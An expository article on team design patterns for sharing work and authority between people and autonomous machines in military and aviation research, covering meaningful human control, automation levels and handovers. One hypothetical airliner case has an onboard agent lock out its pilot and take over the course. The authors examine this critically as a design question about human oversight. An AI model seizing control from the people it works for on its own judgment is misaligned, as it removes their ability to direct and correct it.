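# Team design patterns for human-machine teaming in military autonomy research

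## What the method is for and the ideas it builds on

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and autonomous machines share work, authority and information, usually given as a diagram with a short table. It isn't tied to one task, so the same pattern can fit a drone crew, a warship's operations room or a hospital ward. Much of the work on the method comes from TNO, an independent Dutch applied research organization whose clients include the Dutch Ministry of Defense. Other parts came from groups under NATO's Science and Technology Organization, through which researchers from member countries run joint defense studies. It remains open whether a pattern can specify a control arrangement well enough for anyone to verify it, and whether the pattern still holds when a machine's behavior comes from training rather than from rules that people wrote.

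The method addresses the problem of writing down which decisions machines may make and which stay with people. Suppose a commander has ten drones that can each pick a route and choose what to film. Someone has to specify whether a drone may fly low over a village, who decides that, and whether that person decides before takeoff or during the flight. They also have to specify what the person can see at that moment and how many seconds they have to decide. Researchers in this field call such a drone an agent, meaning a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions in pursuit of a task. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more agents working together over time toward a shared objective.

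Most of these questions would not arise if every drone had a pilot. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of September 2001. A remote operator gave every instruction, so a person decided on each weapon release. The paper also explains why armed forces want machines that can operate without a pilot. The radio link may fail in a tunnel or under jamming. Events may move too fast for a remote operator, as in cyber operations or defense against hypersonic missiles. A swarm may contain more robots than the unit has operators. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) adds that some missions require radio silence to avoid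 detection. In all these cases people still prepare the mission and issue the commands, but they make their decisions at a different point in the process.

### A surveillance drone and its operator

In one example from the 2023 chapter, a drone surveys an area on its own at low altitude, as the operation plan prescribes, while a human watches what it sees. The human has little to do while the drone is over empty ground. When civilians come into view, inspecting the area thoroughly would intrude on their privacy. Van Diggelen and colleagues class this as a moral decision, meaning one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, and they reserve such decisions for the human. The operator takes over and decides whether to keep the drone low or send it higher.

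To make a pattern of this, a designer removes the village and the drone. What is left is a machine that does routine work, a human who watches for a certain kind of situation, and a handover when that situation arises. The designer then adds what the collaboration requires and what speaks for and against it, which are the items that van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, include in each of their tables. With the details of the drone put back in, the entry might look like this:

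| Field | Entry for the surveillance drone |
|---|---|
| Use when | The machine can do the routine part alone, but moral decisions may come up along the way |
| Who does what | The drone surveys; the operator monitors, and takes over on seeing civilians |
| What passes between them | Images from the drone, then control over its altitude |
| Requirements | The operator is available, knows what the drone is doing and has time to take over |
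| Advantage | The drone relieves the operator of routine flying |
| Disadvantage | The operator has the dull job of watching for something that seldom happens |

Entries can also be shorter and more formal than this. *Meaningful Human Control* (van Diggelen, 2019), a set of slides for a NATO seminar, gives a sample record for teleoperation, in which a human steers a machine from a distance. The conditions for using it are that the machine has limited autonomy and skilled operators are available. The record lists a single clear point of control as an advantage and a heavy workload for the human as a disadvantage. It also includes numerical scores for each party's engagement. The human scores 1.0 on steering, while the machine scores 0.1 on steering and 1.0 on carrying out instructions.

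The surveillance task could also follow a different pattern, in which the human forbids the drone to fly low over civilians before it takes off, and the drone keeps to that rule throughout the mission. This is prior control, in which people give the machine instructions, limits or goals before it acts. The operator who takes over in mid-flight exercises real-time control. Prior control gives people time to think and frees them from watching a screen, but they have to foresee what the drone will meet. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a drone on a fixed route that avoids a village's sacred buildings. It comes upon an unexpected funeral procession, for which it has no instructions.

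With both arrangements on paper, a commander, an engineer and a lawyer can compare them before anyone builds or buys anything. That comparison is hard to make from the machine's specifications alone. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns* (2019), van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues explained that this is because a team's behavior emerges from the interactions among its members. They proposed a library of patterns to deal with this, and TNO worked out a drawing notation for the patterns.

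### From buildings to software to teams

The idea of a design pattern comes from architecture. In *A Pattern Language* (1977), the architect Christopher Alexander, with Sara Ishikawa and Murray Silverstein, set out 253 patterns for towns, buildings and rooms. Each pattern describes a recurring problem, explains the forces that make it a problem, and gives the core of a solution that builders can reuse without producing the same building twice. It also refers the reader to the larger patterns it helps complete and the smaller ones that help complete it.

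A well-known entry concerns daylight. People tend to use rooms with windows on two sides and leave rooms lit from one side empty, partly because one-sided light causes glare and makes faces hard to read. A compact floor plan conflicts with this preference because it leaves most rooms with a single outside wall. Alexander's solution is to give each room outdoor space on at least two sides and put windows in both walls. This only works if the building is narrow enough, so the entry is linked to a larger pattern about long, thin wings. Such links make the collection a language, in which a designer picks and combines patterns much as a speaker combines words.

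Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham brought the idea into programming in the late 1980s, where it caught on. A software pattern is a template for solving a kind of problem, not finished code. In the Observer pattern, for instance, one part of a program keeps a list of other parts and notifies them whenever its state changes. Patterns gave programmers tested arrangements and names for them, so they could refer to a design by name instead of explaining it at length.

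Designers of human-machine teams adopted most of Alexander's approach: the recurring problem, the named solution, the drawbacks listed next to the benefits, and the practice of building large patterns from small ones. They have less evidence for their patterns, because Alexander could draw on centuries of rooms and armed forces have had few human-machine teams of this kind. The literature is somewhat inconsistent about what that implies. Van der Waa and colleagues define a design pattern as an evaluated solution and describe team design patterns as proven, yet they call the advantages and disadvantages of their own three patterns hypothesized. "Hypothesized" is the safer description for most patterns in this field, which usually begin as clear proposals that still have to be tested.

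### Loops, supervisors and levels

Engineers and officers described how people and machines share work long before team design patterns existed. The most familiar vocabulary places the human relative to a control loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it takes an important action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human out of the loop can neither approve the machine's actions nor stop them. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass also describe a human before the loop, who gives the machine instructions and then lets it act on its own.

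These phrases describe a person's position but not whether that person can do anything useful in it. A human who must supervise systems that run far faster than people can think may have no effect on them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* gives this as a reason scholars began to ask for control that is "meaningful."

On-the-loop arrangements are a form of supervisory control, in which the machine does the task and a human monitors it and can step in, as an airline pilot does with the autopilot. Supervisory control suits machines that behave predictably in well-defined conditions. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, write that more capable and interactive AI has strained this model. Van Diggelen and colleagues go further and call it insufficient for advanced AI, because it makes the human a failsafe who watches through long, dull hours and then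 suddenly has to act. They argue this without testing it, but Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, prompted by the problems of radar operators, had already shown that people miss more signals after about half an hour of watching.

A supervisor who steps in needs situation awareness, an accurate understanding of what is happening now and what will happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into noticing the relevant things, grasping what they mean, and projecting them into the near future. For the drone operator, that means seeing figures on the screen, recognizing them as civilians, and realizing that the drone will be over them in twenty seconds. In their work on military control, van Diggelen and colleagues widen the term to cover ethical and legal facts, including who would be affected by each possible action. They treat situation awareness as a precondition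 of real-time control, since an operator without it has no good basis for steering the drone.

Levels of automation are numbered scales of how much the machine decides and does. The best-known scale, from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Engineers and policymakers can use the scale to state quickly how much automation they want, and military writers often think in the same terms. NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), a note from the alliance's command-and-control center, quotes a multinational study that calls "the level of human control in the system" an important design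 consideration.

A level by itself leaves much of the design undecided. At level 6, the surveillance drone descends to film a group of people unless the operator objects in time. The operator might have five seconds to object or five minutes, might be watching one drone or eight, and might see live video of the group or just an icon on a map. If the operator objects, the drone might climb and carry on, or it might hand over the controls to someone who has not flown it all day. All of these designs are at level 6, but in some of them the operator's veto is useless.

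Handover causes the most trouble because the receiving side needs time to take over. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that abruptly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic, which shows how a design can give a person an impossible task. The driver is formally in control but has neither the time nor the awareness to act, and is then blamed for a fault in the design, an effect known as a moral crumple zone.

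Defenders of the scales can partly answer this criticism by pointing to a 2000 proposal by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens to rate four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. A drone can then score high on gathering information and low on deciding, which describes it much better than a single number does. The four ratings still do not show timing or what one party tells the other at the moment of handover. Team patterns can accommodate the scales, and Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass treat the choice of a level as one way to design real-time control. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) objects more broadly to approaches that divide control between the system and its human operator. It argues that patterns should give a truer picture of the team as a whole, including the staff of a military headquarters.

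### What counts as meaningful control

In this literature, meaningful human control is the standard for judging whether an arrangement is good enough. The phrase comes from the legal and political debate over lethal autonomous weapons, where it long had no agreed definition. Most of the pattern research uses a working definition from a NATO exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, whose members included TNO, NASA and American, British, German and Swedish research institutes. As van Diggelen presented it in 2019, people have meaningful human control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not.

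Each part of the definition can fail separately. An operator who sees only an icon does not make an informed choice. One who sees the civilians clearly, but only after the drone has passed over them, lacks time. One who sees them early but whose command is blocked by jamming has no influence. The team also specified that an informed person must understand both the situation and the system, and be able to predict how the system will behave. This requirement is hard to meet with a learned agent, whose behavior comes from training on data or experience.

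It is less clear how early control can be exercised and still count as "in sufficient time". In the 2019 slides, control can be exercised anywhere from seconds to days before its effect. Two years later, van der Waa and colleagues restated the definition, extending the range to months and including the design of the system. Under the wider range, people who choose an agent's training data can count as exercising control. The definition also becomes easier to satisfy, since almost every machine had a designer who made informed choices at some point.

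Philosophers approached the same standard through the question of responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires that one can trace the system's actions back to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who designed it or works with it.

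The drone on its fixed route past the sacred buildings meets the tracing condition because the person who planned the route knew what the buildings meant to the village. When the funeral procession appears, the drone fails the tracking condition because the mourners are a reason to turn away and nothing in its instructions lets it respond to them. A designer who notices this at the design stage can add a way for the drone to call its operator, if the mission allows a radio link and someone is ready to answer.

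## 2016–2018: NATO researchers begin to catalogue patterns

HFM-247, a NATO research task group on human-autonomy teaming under the Human Factors and Medicine Panel, took up team design patterns. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues credit Axel Schulte, Mark Neerincx and Douglas Lange with proposing to diagram such teams using one small set of elements. Members of HFM-247 then tried the method on their own projects to see how widely it applied. These projects seemed to have little in common. NASA was studying airliners with a single pilot, American researchers were building software for commanding mixed groups of unmanned vehicles, and Dutch researchers were working on robots for disaster response. Much of this early work appeared together at a conference in Toronto in July 2016.

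### Humans, agents and tools

Schulte, Donath and Lange (2016) supplied the vocabulary in *Design Patterns for Human-Cognitive Agent Teaming*. They disliked the loose use of the word "autonomous" and adopted "cognitive agent" for automation that takes on perception, planning or decision-making that people used to do.

In their method, before drawing any machine, the designer writes down the objective of the work, such as an order to photograph a target, then what the work takes in and what it should change in the world. In their example, an airline flight gets its objective from the airline's dispatchers and exchanges requests and clearances with air traffic control. Dispatching and traffic control are separate work processes, so they lie outside the system the designer is drawing.

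Each part inside the boundary is either a worker or a tool. A worker knows the objective, breaks it into tasks and pursues it unprompted, while a tool performs a task only when a worker assigns it. At least one worker must be human. Schulte and his co-authors count a set of machines with no person in it as a tool, however capable it is. A green arrow shows a hierarchical relation, in which one party gives the other tasks, and a blue connector shows a heterarchical one, in which the two cooperate.

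A designer can make an agent a tool or a worker, which gives the two basic patterns. In delegation, a human gives the agent a task, and the agent serves as a tool that works out the details and operates simpler tools to complete it. In the associate pattern, the agent is a worker alongside the human. It pursues the same objective on its own initiative and helps where it detects a need, but it has no authority to set or question the objective.

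The two patterns address different problems. Delegation lets one person do the work of a crew or direct several vehicles, but people make new kinds of mistakes as the automation grows more complex. The associate is meant to counter those mistakes by drawing the human's attention to something or by taking over tasks at a busy moment. To do this well, it has to infer what the human is thinking, which is very demanding, although the diagram shows only a blue connector.

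Hybrid patterns combine the two. In one of them, the box on the left, for workers, holds a pilot and an agent joined by a blue connector. A green arrow runs from this box to a second box, for tools, where another agent is drawn above the controls of an unmanned aircraft. Suppose the pilot orders a search of a valley. The agent in the tools box plans and flies the route, while the agent beside the pilot points out that the pilot has not checked the aircraft's fuel for some time. Neither agent may decide to search a different valley. Other configurations in the paper give the human several delegated agents, each with its own vehicle, or a team of agents that coordinate among themselves.

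Schulte and colleagues break every such drawing into pairs. The three that matter most for their purposes are a human over a tool (ordinary supervisory control), a human over an agent, and a human beside an agent. They exclude any pair in which an agent is over a human. They do not test any of this. Their design guidelines come from their own experience, and their examples from systems that already existed.

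### Variations on delegation

"Human over agent" still covers many arrangements. Miller (2016), in *Sub-patterns for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, set out to divide them up, and he wanted to pair every solution in the catalogue with a description of the problem it addresses. For supervisory control as a whole, the problem is that people want things done in a particular way but can't, or would rather not, do all the work themselves.

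He summarizes the conflict as a triangle of workload, unpredictability and competence. At a given level of team competence, handing more work to machines leaves the human members with less to do but makes it harder for them to predict what will happen. Better design can sometimes reduce both workload and unpredictability.

Miller then lists features that distinguish one kind of delegation from another. The first is the form of the instruction. A goal leaves the agent room to find its own way, whereas a detailed plan makes the agent more predictable but fails more easily when circumstances change. A supervisor who knows too little to give either can state priorities instead. Another feature is separation in time and distance. Miller hypothesizes that instructions are most detailed at middle distances, because a supervisor close by can step in and one far away knows too little about the scene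 to give detailed instructions. The remaining features are the size of the task, how often the agent must ask permission, which stages it handles (from gathering information to acting), and whether it can carry on without a communications link.

His examples come from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system to help the two pilots of an attack and scout helicopter. On contact with the enemy, the system could prepare a report for headquarters and work out where the helicopter might take cover.

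| Feature | Finding cover | Reporting the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A goal, with limits and values that define a good location | A goal, with limits on sending the report without approval |
| Separation | Practically none | Some, because the crew authorizes automatic sending before the mission |
| Size of task | Very small: compute locations and show them | Somewhat larger: prepare the report, show it and send it |
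| Stages | Gathering and analyzing information | Gathering, analyzing and acting |
| Autonomy | Very high: the crew cannot interrupt the recommendation | Intermediate: the crew usually reviews and edits the report |
| Connection | Continuous | Continuous |

The autonomy row shows why one number is a poor summary. The cover function gets the higher rating, but it only displays locations on a screen, and the pilots still decide where to fly. The separation row is less convincing. The crew also authorizes the search for cover before the mission, but Miller records a gap in time only for the report. Two designers could easily describe the same helicopter differently, which would make it hard to check a system against its pattern. Miller used these two functions to illustrate his scheme and did not test whether it helps people design better functions.

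### An airliner with one pilot

NASA's project explored removing one pilot from the two-person cockpit, at least on domestic flights. The remaining pilot gets an onboard agent and more help from the airline's dispatcher, who also has an agent and handles many flights. If an emergency needs more attention than the dispatcher can spare, a pilot on the ground joins in and can fly the aircraft remotely.

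Shively and colleagues built their pattern by working through an incident on a flight from San Francisco to Boston, adding to the drawing whatever each step called for:

1. A sensor detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. The researchers draw it as a tool with a communication link.
2. The pilot asks for a diagnosis, and the automation reports a leak in the left tank. Since it now has to reason, the researchers redraw it as an agent under the pilot's supervision.
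3. The pilot tells the agent to manage the fuel. It opens the cross-feed and shuts off the right-hand pumps, so that the engines draw on the leaking tank.
4. The pilot and the dispatcher discuss landing elsewhere, which adds a cooperative link.
5. The dispatcher has the ground agent plan the diversion.
6. The dispatcher sends the new flight plan up, and the pilot checks and accepts it.
7. The agent on board clears the plan with air traffic control, and the pilot tells it to carry the plan out.

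They then tried the finished diagram on a thunderstorm in the path of a flight to Chicago. This time traffic control rejected the first plan and demanded a six-minute delay. The onboard agent offered two options: the aircraft could slow down, which saves fuel but gives the storm time to grow or move, or it could pass the storm and circle on the far side. The pilot chose to circle and cleared this directly with the controllers. The diagram fitted except for that conversation and an unused link between the onboard agent and the dispatcher. Shively and colleagues admit that the fit is perhaps unsurprising, because NASA's plan for single-pilot flights had already fixed who works with whom. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the pattern would suit a different organization.

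A third case did not fit the diagram because the agent ends up supervising the human, a relation that Schulte and his co-authors had left out of their notation. On the approach to Washington, at 424 feet, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and turns toward the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The agent warns the pilot, then locks the pilot out, corrects the course and informs the dispatcher.

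The dispatcher's authority to give control back to the pilot arguably keeps a human above the agent, as the original rule requires, but it might come too late, and with too little information, to count as meaningful human control. Someone looking after many flights would struggle to find out within 30 seconds what is happening, let alone judge whether the agent is right. The pattern shows the reversal of authority only as a change to a single link, and the researchers concluded that their patterns might need to show authority explicitly.

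They also spent considerable time debating which pieces of automation were agents and which were tools, a difficulty familiar from Miller's examples. To settle such questions, they borrowed rating scales: Endsley's levels of situation awareness, Sheridan's levels of automation, and NOTECHS, a scheme for rating the non-technical skills of airline crews. The agent that manages the leaking fuel scores nine on Sheridan's scale because it tells the pilot only if necessary. Ratings like this let others see a judgment and dispute it.

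All three incidents were paper exercises. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Shively, 2017), a May 2017 briefing to HFM-247, presented findings from one simulation and described two more in progress. The simulations concerned NASA's general principles of teaming, such as automation that explains the reasoning behind its recommendations. NASA listed the patterns as a separate goal.

### Working agreements and overrides

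Lange also worked on IMPACT, an American project that aimed to let a few people command several teams of unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground, and on and under the water. Its patterns concern the people at the consoles and a program called the task manager, which in 2016 was a prototype missing some functions. The task manager monitors a chat channel, among other things, for signs that a job needs doing, then creates a task and assigns it to a person, an agent or both.

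The IMPACT developers drew their forces from research on human and team performance, whereas Alexander's concerned things like daylight and floor plans. The IMPACT forces include motivation, expertise, communication and team members' shared understanding of how the work gets done. Each entry also lists what the pattern demands of people and how it affects them.

In their "instructor and student" pattern, the task manager learns from its user to recognize when a new task is needed. It treats what the user does in each situation as a label for that situation, and it also learns when the user corrects a mistaken task. Teaching takes effort, and a user under stress may stop, in which case the task manager cannot help with tasks it never learned to recognize. If its sensors or algorithms are poor, the user will justifiably lose trust in it.

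This makes it an early pattern for a learned agent. It assigns someone to teach the agent and lists what can go wrong. Its final measure of success is the number and quality of tasks the pair completes. This is a reasonable way to judge past work, but it does not show what the agent will do in a situation its instructor never labeled.

"Working agreements" are rules that users set in advance for how the task manager may assign work. One agreement might let it assign routine tasks freely but require it to ask before assigning anything to a person who is already busy. The rules make the task manager more predictable and give users a say in decisions it would otherwise make from its own models. Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues returned to this pattern a year later in *A Design Pattern for Working Agreements in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2017).

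With the "ultimate override", a human takes full control and the agreements no longer apply. The developers recommend it where law or ethics makes a person responsible, or where the agent's models are known to be inadequate. In Schulte's notation, the relationship changes from cooperation to command. The drawback is that the human and the agent no longer share an understanding of the job, and all the initiative falls on the human. An override may make people more willing to use the agent, but it may also lead them to trust it too little. The developers planned experiments on how the patterns affect people and teams, but had no results to report in 2016.

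The Dutch contribution, by Neerincx, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Leo van Breda, dealt with people and robots responding to disasters. According to TU Delft's summary, *Team Design Patterns*, it contains three example patterns. One, like the American pattern, covers working agreements, which people can adjust to the context. The American pattern had drawn on earlier Dutch research. Another keeps an operator near the workstation when immediate action may be needed. The last helps manage many simultaneous interactions between people and agents.

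The workstation pattern covers the operator's physical location, which diagrams of boxes and arrows leave out. An operator with full authority to intervene may still be away from the workstation. The Dutch format records whether the parties are in the same place, along with who they are and whether their relation is supervisory, collaborative or both.

It also gives each pattern a status. A "proto" pattern is still under construction, while a "grounded" one has support such as an experiment.

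### Starting from what each party needs

In 2018, NATO held a symposium on human-autonomy teaming, HFM-300. Some papers presented ontologies, formal vocabularies that software can process. Matthew Johnson, Micael Vignati and Daniel Duran presented interdependence analysis, a rival way of designing teams. It builds on coactive design, an approach Johnson had helped develop at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where he works.

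In coactive design, Johnson and his colleagues ask what the human and the machine need from each other during a task, whereas a designer who divides up tasks asks which of them should do each one. Some of these needs are strict, because the task fails without help. Others are opportunities, where one party could manage alone but would do better with help. To support either kind, the parties must be able to see enough of each other's state (observability), predict each other's actions (predictability) and direct each other when necessary (directability).

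The analysis takes the form of a table in which the designer breaks the job into steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For each ability, the designer rates whether the party doing the work can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it at all. The designer also rates whether the other party's help is necessary, could improve reliability or speed, or is impossible. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats both ratings.

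Take the surveillance drone that comes upon a funeral procession. Part of its table might look like this, with the drone doing the work and the operator in support:

| Ability | Drone | Operator's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot people on the ground | Can do it, but misses some in shade | Improves reliability | Video on which the operator can mark a person the drone has missed |
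| Recognize a funeral | Can supply images but needs help | Necessary | A call to the operator, and a place for the drone to wait for the answer |
| Climb to a new height | Can do it alone | Not needed | A display of what the drone will do next |

With the roles reversed, the operator has to spot people but may miss them after an hour of watching empty fields. The drone can improve reliability by flagging anything that moves. Each party can therefore cover for the other's lapses without either handing over the controls. A pattern in which the drone surveys and the operator takes over on seeing civilians does not include this kind of help. Engineers can also use the last column to check how long the call takes to reach the operator and whether the drone waits for an answer.

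One advantage of the catalogue is that it separates ability from permission. If a later drone recognized funerals as well as any operator, the interdependence table would show that it needs no help, even though the law or the commander might still require a human to decide. The ultimate override covers such cases because it is justified by responsibility, not by who is better at the job. A catalogue entry also records known drawbacks for later projects and gives people a name to use in meetings. An interdependence table applies to one job and one team, and it grows quickly as the designer splits the job into finer steps.

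The strongest practical evidence for coactive design comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition held in 2013 by the American defense research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated disaster-response robot in three tasks, and the Florida institute's team, which used the method, won. The win shows that skilled engineers can build a good system with coactive design, but not how much the method contributed, since the teams differed in many other ways.

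More recent research supports measuring interdependence separately. In *Who Is Helping Whom?*, researchers paired state-of-the-art agents with human participants, and with learned models of humans, in Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen. They counted how often one player's actions relied on the other's. The teams showed consistently low interdependence, and a better score did not necessarily mean better teamwork, although earlier work had taken the agents' high scores as a sign of cooperation. Low interdependence is not a problem when one party can do the job alone. The finding matters to someone who has drawn a cooperative link between a human and a learned agent and wants to know whether they cooperate at all.

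Later researchers combined the two approaches, using coactive design to develop patterns that show members of mixed teams, in real time, who depends on whom.

HFM-247's final report recommended six areas for further research, including human control, team design patterns for evolving behavior, and co-learning, in which people and agents learn to work with each other. The 2016 patterns barely addressed evolving behavior. The instructor and student pattern came closest, but its diagram stays the same however much the agent learns.

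## 2018–2021: A drawing language for human-machine teams

The diagrams of 2016 show who works with whom, but little of how a team changes during a mission. NASA's researchers needed seven numbered steps to describe the fuel leak, and their finished diagram kept only the links. Van Diggelen, Neerincx and others at TNO wanted drawings that also show changes, such as an operator taking control back from a drone. They proposed a library of patterns in a paper that first appeared in 2018. In a 2019 paper, van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson, one of the people behind coactive design, set out a drawing language.

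### A library for designers and agents

Van Diggelen and colleagues proposed two uses for their library. Designers would consult it while building an agent, to decide what kind of teammate the agent should be. The finished agent would also use the patterns during operations, to help the team develop and to deal with problems. For example, an agent with a pattern for a good handover could detect that the operator had skipped a step and ask for it.

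Having agents use the patterns is the more ambitious of the two uses because software can't do much with a sketch. The patterns therefore refer to a team ontology, which software can process. According to TU Delft's overview, a pattern can concern one member or the whole team, and it can be constructive or destructive. Destructive patterns are worth recording if agents are to use the library, since an agent has to recognize a problem before it can help with it. The examples, which came from spaceflight and railways, include a huddle for solving problems together and the Resiliencer, a display that helps a team reflect on its work afterwards.

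A library of team design patterns is only worth building if patterns from one setting are useful in another. In *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2023), van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown this for team patterns drawn from actual designs. They derived patterns from four use cases, including firefighting and wildlife monitoring, and judged the patterns reusable across domains.

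### How to draw a team

Van Diggelen and Johnson wanted their language to be simple enough for non-experts to use when discussing a design, general enough to cover many kinds of teamwork, and descriptive enough to make the differences between designs clear. They also wanted it to have enough structure to lead from an intuitive drawing to a formal specification.

These aims are in tension, because every symbol that helps distinguish two designs is one more for a commander or a nurse to learn. Van Stijn (2021) applied the language to diabetes care in a master's thesis, *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, and describes the same tension between uncluttered drawings and the detail that a particular system needs.

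The table below combines van Stijn's account of the language with the one on a course site at TU Delft.

| Element | Meaning | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A human or machine that does some of the work | A figure of a person or a robot |
| Physical work | Handling objects in the world | An object in the figure's hands, filled in |
| Cognitive work | Thinking or processing information | The figure's head, filled in |
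| Direct work | Work that brings the team closer to its goal | A strong, solid fill |
| Indirect work | Work that makes the team more effective without bringing it closer to the goal | A pale or dotted fill |
| Off-task work | Work that has nothing to do with the team's goal | A dark gray fill |
| Amount of work | How much of the actor's effort the work takes | A partly filled head or object |
| Communication | An open channel between two actors | A dotted line between them |
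| Supervision | One actor oversees another | The same line, with an arrow to show who supervises whom |
| Frame | One division of the work, which lasts for a time | A single picture |
| Transition | The change from one frame to the next | A solid arrow between the frames |
| Initiative | The actor that starts the change | A dotted arrow from that actor to the solid one |

In joint work, more than one actor performs the same task. A simple example is the teleoperation record with the numerical scores, which also appears in van Diggelen (2019), in *Human and AI*. The human and the machine both contribute to the steering, which is listed there as direct cognitive work. A designer shows their scores by filling all of the human's head and a tenth of the machine's. The machine also holds a completely filled object, because carrying out the instructions is direct physical work.

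This example shows how a drawing can lead to a specification, with each filled shape becoming a line of text that gives an actor, a type of work and a number. The text can also include details the drawing lacks, such as the channel for monitoring, which here is sound. In the same year, *A Formal Graphical Language of Interdependence in Teamwork* (Wei, Hindriks and colleagues, 2019) gave its own diagrams a formal semantics, which defines precisely what each one means.

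The other idea is nesting, in which a complete small pattern becomes part of a larger one. A designer who has drawn a supervisory control pattern can reuse it as one phase of a longer mission. Van Diggelen's slides list nesting and time as the language's focus.

Van Stijn illustrates change over time with Jason, a blind man whose robotic guide dog is leading him to a doctor's appointment. They have to turn right at a junction, but someone cries for help from the left. In the simplest drawing, the dog guides and Jason follows, and a team built to that pattern might walk on. In the next, Jason also scans for anything unusual, which is indirect work because it doesn't bring them closer to the doctor. If he notices something, he starts a transition to a second frame, where the dog stands still while he decides whether to change the route. In the most elaborate version, the dog scans too. Either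 can start the transition, and the dog helps Jason decide, perhaps by estimating how urgent the cry is.

The distinction between direct and indirect work matters here because a list of only the tasks that get Jason to the doctor would leave out the scanning, which is the team's only means of responding to the cry. Much of what people do around capable machines is indirect work of this kind, including monitoring, explaining and getting ready to take over.

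### Phased autonomy, step by step

*Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) uses the language to describe information agents, which are programs that observe and act entirely within computer networks, such as spam filters. The physical world doesn't limit their speed as it does a robot's, so people can easily fall behind.

The example is intelligence analysis. Someone has seen an unknown drone near a military site, and an analyst has to judge whether it is part of preparations for an attack, is there for espionage, or is unimportant. The analyst picks sources, such as Twitter feeds and camera streams, and searches them for relevant items. After checking an item's reliability, the analyst may count it as support for one of the explanations. This often raises new questions, which start another round.

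In the pattern called phased autonomy, the analyst begins by hand and later passes the work to the machine. Someone with a pencil could draw it as follows:

1. Draw a frame for manual work. Fill the analyst's head solidly, since judging information is direct cognitive work, and leave the machine's head empty.
2. Some distance to the right, draw a frame for autonomous work. Fill the machine's head solidly. Add a small dotted fill to the analyst's head for monitoring, and a supervision line between the two.
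3. Draw a handover frame in the gap. Van Stijn classes handing over tasks as indirect work, so both heads get a dotted fill.
4. Connect the frames with solid arrows from manual work to handover and from handover to autonomous work. Add a dotted arrow from the analyst to the first of these, because the analyst chooses when to hand over.
5. Add a route back to manual work through another handover, because the analyst may have to resume the task.

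The first and last frames are themselves basic patterns, so this is also an example of nesting. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the transition includes a handover phase and that the human still gives the machine some attention afterwards, both of which designers often overlook.

The handover matters because the analyst and the agents each know things the other needs. The analyst may have found that one camera's clock is wrong, or may lack permission to search a certain private account. Without this information, the agents will trust the camera's clock and may search the account. When the agents hand the work back, the analyst has to learn what they collected and why they favor one explanation. If an engineer's drawing has an arrow straight from manual to autonomous work, the engineer has no reason to build support for either exchange or allow time for it.

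The small dotted fill in the analyst's head shows that monitoring the agents still takes some attention. This matters for staffing, because an analyst whose agents do the work is not entirely free for other duties. If monitoring one group of agents takes a tenth of a person's attention, ten groups could take all of it, even though each drawing shows someone with little to do. Monitoring also makes it possible for the analyst to take the work back, since an analyst who has stopped following the agents would need a much longer handover.

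Suppose the design documents gave only levels of automation, with level 1 while the analyst works by hand and level 6 after that. At level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the human can still object before the computer acts. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts an eight-level scale from NASA for naval drones, and at level 6 on that scale a human can intervene only once the machine has started. The paper names each level because a number alone can hide its meaning. Even when everyone uses the same scale, the two levels describe the arrangement before and after the change but leave out the handover. They also don't specify how much of the analyst's attention goes into monitoring.

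The drawing includes a handover frame but doesn't show how long the handover takes. To find out whether a given handover is long enough, researchers have to put people in the situation and observe them.

Van Diggelen and colleagues built a tool for such experiments, the Collaborative Intelligence Analysis tool, which has three modes. The manual mode is slow and tedious. In the autonomous mode, simulated agents collect and process information by themselves, but the human cannot correct their mistakes, keep them away from sensitive sources, or guide them with experience and common sense. The collaborative mode was a first attempt to combine the strengths of both. In 2021 the patterns had yet to be compared empirically. Comparing the three modes would show which works best when used throughout a case, but an experiment on phased autonomy would also need analysts to switch modes partway through.

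### The table that goes with the diagram

A full pattern has a diagram of the arrangement and a text table giving the reasons for and against it. Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, made such tables for firefighters who deal with hazardous substances. The agent was part of a system that displays a gas cloud and predicts its spread from weather data, chemical sensors and firefighters' reports.

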